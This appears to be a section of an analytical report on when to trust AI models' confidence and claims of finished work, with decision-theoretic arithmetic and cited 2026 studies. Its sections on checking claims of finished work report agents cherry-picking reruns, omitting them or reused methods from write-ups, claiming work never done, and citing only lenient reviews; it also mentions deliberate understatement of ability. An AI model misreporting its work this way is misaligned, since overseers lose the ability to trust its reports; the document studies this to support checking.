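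Near the threshold, checking the finished work is more useful than refining the forecast. Let p be the chance of success, G the gain from using correct work, and L the loss from using incorrect work. A check that always reveals whether the work is correct is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, before subtracting its cost. If G and L are both 1, the check is worth 0.50 when the chance of success is 50 percent and 0.05 when it is 5 or 95 percent.

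It is also hard to verify from experience that a model meets a high threshold. To show with 95 percent confidence that its success rate on a kind of task is above 95 percent, a user would need to see it succeed 59 times in a row. With a threshold this high, the close decisions would be about tasks the model has a 90 or 98 percent chance of completing, which most people would say it can do.

### Asking a human when confidence is below 80

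Many designs for AI systems let the model act alone when it is confident and pass the case to a person when it isn't. A typical rule is to ask a person whenever the model's stated confidence falls below 80%.

The confidence cut-off below which a model should ask a human depends on the cost of asking. Suppose a right answer is worth G, a wrong one costs L, and a human answer costs c and is always right. If the model's probability of being right is p, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)(G + L) is more than c, or when p is below 1 − c/(G + L). If a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one costs $4 and a human answer costs $1, the cut-off is 80 percent. If the human answer costs 25 cents, the cut-off rises to 95 percent. A fixed cut-off of 80 percent is therefore right only for particular costs, and only if the model is right 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence.

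A model's stated confidence can fail to identify its wrong answers, as *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study tested eight models, and one of its tasks asked for answers to 12 short factual questions, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8 right by the automated scoring. It stated 100 on 11 questions and 95 on the other, which asked when the Library of Alexandria burned and which it got right. A system that passed answers with a confidence below 80 to a person would have passed on none of the wrong ones. With a cut-off of 96, it would have passed on only the correct answer about the Library of Alexandria.

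With only 12 answers, eight correct is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 90 percent. Two of the four misses were scoring errors. The program rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because its key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because its key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting those as correct raises Flash's score to 10 of 12 and reduces its overconfidence from 33 points to 16. This weakens the evidence that Flash was badly wrong about its accuracy, but it does not affect the point about the rule, which depends only on the confidence Flash stated for the answers it did get wrong.

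Flash was not the only extreme case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model each gave the same confidence for all 12 questions, so any cut-off would accept all of a model's answers or none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied its confidence much more, averaging 92 on right answers and 79 on wrong ones. Oliveira concludes that the rule would have worked properly for Sonnet, but these averages aren't enough to show that, because a mean of 79 could come from one wrong answer rated at 50 and several others rated well above 80.

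Another task had 24 questions with numerical answers and a confidence scale from 1 to 10. On this task, Flash's confidence had a correlation of 0.55 with whether it was right, the highest of the eight models. That figure is rough, because its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.80 and the task's human raters agreed with one another only about as often as they would by chance. Still, a company that tested a confidence cut-off on one kind of question could find it useless on another kind with the same model.

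The problem is similar on coding tasks. Across the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, ordinary reviewers gave 72 percent of the failed repairs at least a 70 percent chance of being correct. The share fell to 45 percent when reviewers had to look for bugs first, so accepting every repair rated at 70 or above would still have let through nearly half of the failures.

A better way to choose a cut-off is to find the stated confidence above which enough of the model's past answers were right. No cut-off will work for a model whose stated confidence barely varies.

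### When someone checks a claim of finished work

An agent that hands in its work also claims, at least implicitly, that the work is done. In 2026, several groups compared such claims on research tasks with what the agents had achieved, and found that the two matched poorly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique. Owen and Bye judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

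Sol's technique achieved, by a generous estimate, 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and part of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. After adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5 claimed that its technique brought an improvement, but it brought none.

Both agents had inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the better ones. If a useless change gives scores that vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. Transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent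 behaviour.

Owen and Bye also found that the write-ups were detailed and not directly untrue, but omitted that the agents' methods did little or already existed. A reader who checked each sentence would have found few errors and still come away with the wrong idea. This is one test with one target technique, and they present it as an early result.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected far more submissions. Scientists, most of them with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote one paper per follow-up. When an agent ended its session, the software relaunched it until the agent judged its own submission complete or had run five rounds.

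None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent never did or reported numbers that did not match the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

The check was strict, since failing any one item on the integrity list meant failing the whole check. One such failure could be a mismatch between the paper and its code, which may be due to carelessness. But the task description stated every condition, so the agents did not fail because of hidden requirements, as may happen with software tests. The judge was an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which leaves Astra's own score open to doubt. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own repairs more generously than another model's.

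Studies in this area often rely on a single AI judge or on expert opinion. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that no earlier study known to its authors compared integrity verdicts, claim by claim, with those of people judging blind. A different judge could therefore produce a rate other than 114 in 135, but any rate near that would still mean that an agent's statement that its research is finished is weak evidence that it is.

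Human experts reached similar verdicts on a smaller sample. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, so they were not neutral. But the agents had sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, which had already identified many of the same problems. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Citing the most favorable of several reviews inflates a result, as does reporting the best of several runs.

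Checks built into the process can narrow the gap between claimed and actual success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none had passed verification. The gap closed only when the system itself, and not just the agent's instructions, required verification.

Open problems in mathematics offer a cleaner comparison, because a proof is either valid or not. Khaitan and colleagues' model had forecast, in effect, that it would settle about 54 of 87 conjectures, and it settled nine. It made these forecasts in advance, and it may do better at judging a finished proof. Checking can also take little effort if someone writes the proof in a formal language, since a program can then verify every step. The program can't check whether the formal statement is the one that mathematicians care about, or whether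 it is new. It would have accepted a valid proof of any of the 13 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues dropped because they were already solved or badly stated.

### What a model's opinion adds to a capability test

Before a model's release, developers and outside evaluators test what it can do. If they can run a task many times, the pass rate directly measures whether the model can do it, and asking the model adds no information.

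A model's opinion of whether it can do a task can still help evaluators decide what to run. Khaitan and colleagues' model settled nine conjectures, four of which were among the 17 it rated highest, whereas 17 conjectures picked at random would have included fewer than two of the nine on average. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was associated with errors in the official answers of Humanity's Last Exam, so high confidence in an answer marked wrong is also a reason to check the test. If a model attributes its failure to a missing tool or too small a budget, an evaluator can supply the tool or raise the budget and test the model again.

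A model's statement that it *cannot* do something is much weaker evidence. Recent models underestimated their own general ability when Variengien asked them, and a model could also understate it deliberately. Suppose that wrongly treating a dangerous ability as absent is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. Under the delegation rule, an evaluator should then drop the precaution only when at least 99 percent sure that the ability is absent. The experiments on self-prediction give no reason to think that a model's statement can justify that much certainty.

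The model's account of how it succeeded needs checking as well. Owen and Bye also gave their task to GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It got the highest score of any model with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. They found this out because the transcript showed Astra searching the code for SDPO by name. Evaluators who relied on the write-up would have credited Astra with discovering a method it mostly remembered.

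### What each remedy costs and what it leaves unsolved

| Remedy | Main cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on past results | A set of tasks with known outcomes, then almost nothing per task | Poor ranking; a change of task or model |
| A record by type of task | Recording and sorting outcomes continually | Differences between tasks of one type |
| Independent checks | From cents for an AI review to days for an expert | Faults that the checker can't see |
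| Repeated attempts | The full price of each attempt | Tasks the model always fails; choosing between attempts |

Recalibration usually takes the least work. A hundred past tasks are enough to estimate a success rate of 35 percent to within about 9 percentage points, which would show that a claim of 73 percent is far too high. In the example at the start of this section, recalibration saves the user the loss of 0.30 per task but earns nothing more.

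A correction to a model's confidence also holds only for tasks like those used to derive it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do on real work because their builders favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. If so, a model recalibrated on a benchmark would still be overconfident on real work.

Asking agents for their confidence may make them less likely to succeed. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success over five benchmarks and five models fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent as the agents had to report their uncertainty in more elaborate ways. The drop is small, but it would apply to every task.

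#### A record by type of task

A record of results by type of task improves the ranking of tasks by likely success without asking the model anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed, on their own, 79 percent of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

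Suppose a team has equal numbers of these three types of task, and a success gains as much as a failure loses. Taking that amount as 1, delegating everything loses an average of 0.07 per task, while delegating only the monitoring gains 0.19 per task, averaged over the whole set. If the three success rates were used as forecasts, their AUROC on this mix would be 0.74, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex's judgements of its own repairs. This comparison favours the success rates, because the three types differ far more than one software repair differs from another. The rates can't rank tasks within a type, because every task of that type gets the same forecast.

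Records also go out of date. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. A team that required a success rate of at least 40 percent would have been right to decline such tasks in March, but should have been delegating them by October. Part of the rise may have come from a change in the tasks themselves. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. A success rate measured on tasks that experienced people chose to delegate is probably too high for someone who delegates everything.

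Someone also has to judge each outcome correctly before it is recorded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also uses past results to make a forecast for each task. This brought only a modest gain on SWE-bench Verified, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of predicting that a single repair attempt will fail. This difficulty would be expected if many of the failures are due to chance.

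#### Independent checks

A check can make an unreliable agent profitable. GPT-5.2-Codex makes 35 correct repairs in every 100 tasks. If each correct repair is worth $50 and a perfect check lets the user discard the wrong ones, the repairs bring in an average of $17.50 per task, so the check pays for itself if it costs less than that. If a wrong repair loses as much as a correct one earns, a check that passes 90 percent of correct repairs and 20 percent of wrong ones would bring in only a little over $9 per task.

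Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding review cost only 52 cents per repair, but it separated correct repairs from wrong ones far less well than this. Better checks tend to take more work, and much of that work is deciding what to check for. The researchers who gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. Automated grading takes an intermediate amount of work. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took about 14 hours on average to produce a submission, and the AI judge took about 28 minutes to grade one, but it needed a list of conditions that a scientist had approved beforehand.

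The harm from relying on a wrong claim also depends on what people can see. Running the tests for a repair will catch a crash but may miss a requirement that no test covers. Owen and Bye read transcripts to find that agents had reported only selected runs, which a reader of the finished write-up could not have discovered. A model that checks the work may also make the same mistakes as the model that did it.

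#### Repeated attempts

A model with a 35 percent chance of success on every task would solve 88 percent of them at least once in five independent attempts. Real gains are smaller because the chance of success varies between tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' DeepSWE-preview agent had nearly the same success rate on a single attempt, but solved only 53 percent of tasks in five. More attempts don't help on tasks the agent can't do.

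The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Without a way to check the answers, picking one of the five at random is no better than making one attempt. Choosing the most common answer helps if the model is usually right when it is consistent, but the models Yax and colleagues tested gave some wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

If a user can reliably check the result, another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success multiplied by the value of a success is more than the price of the attempt and the check. That chance falls with each failure. Suppose half of a user's tasks have a 90 percent chance of success and half have a 5 percent chance, and the user can't tell them apart. The first attempt succeeds 47.5 percent of the time. If it fails, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and the second attempt has only a 13 percent chance of success. If a success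 is worth $50, the second attempt is worth making when the attempt and check together cost less than about $6.50, whatever confidence the model states.
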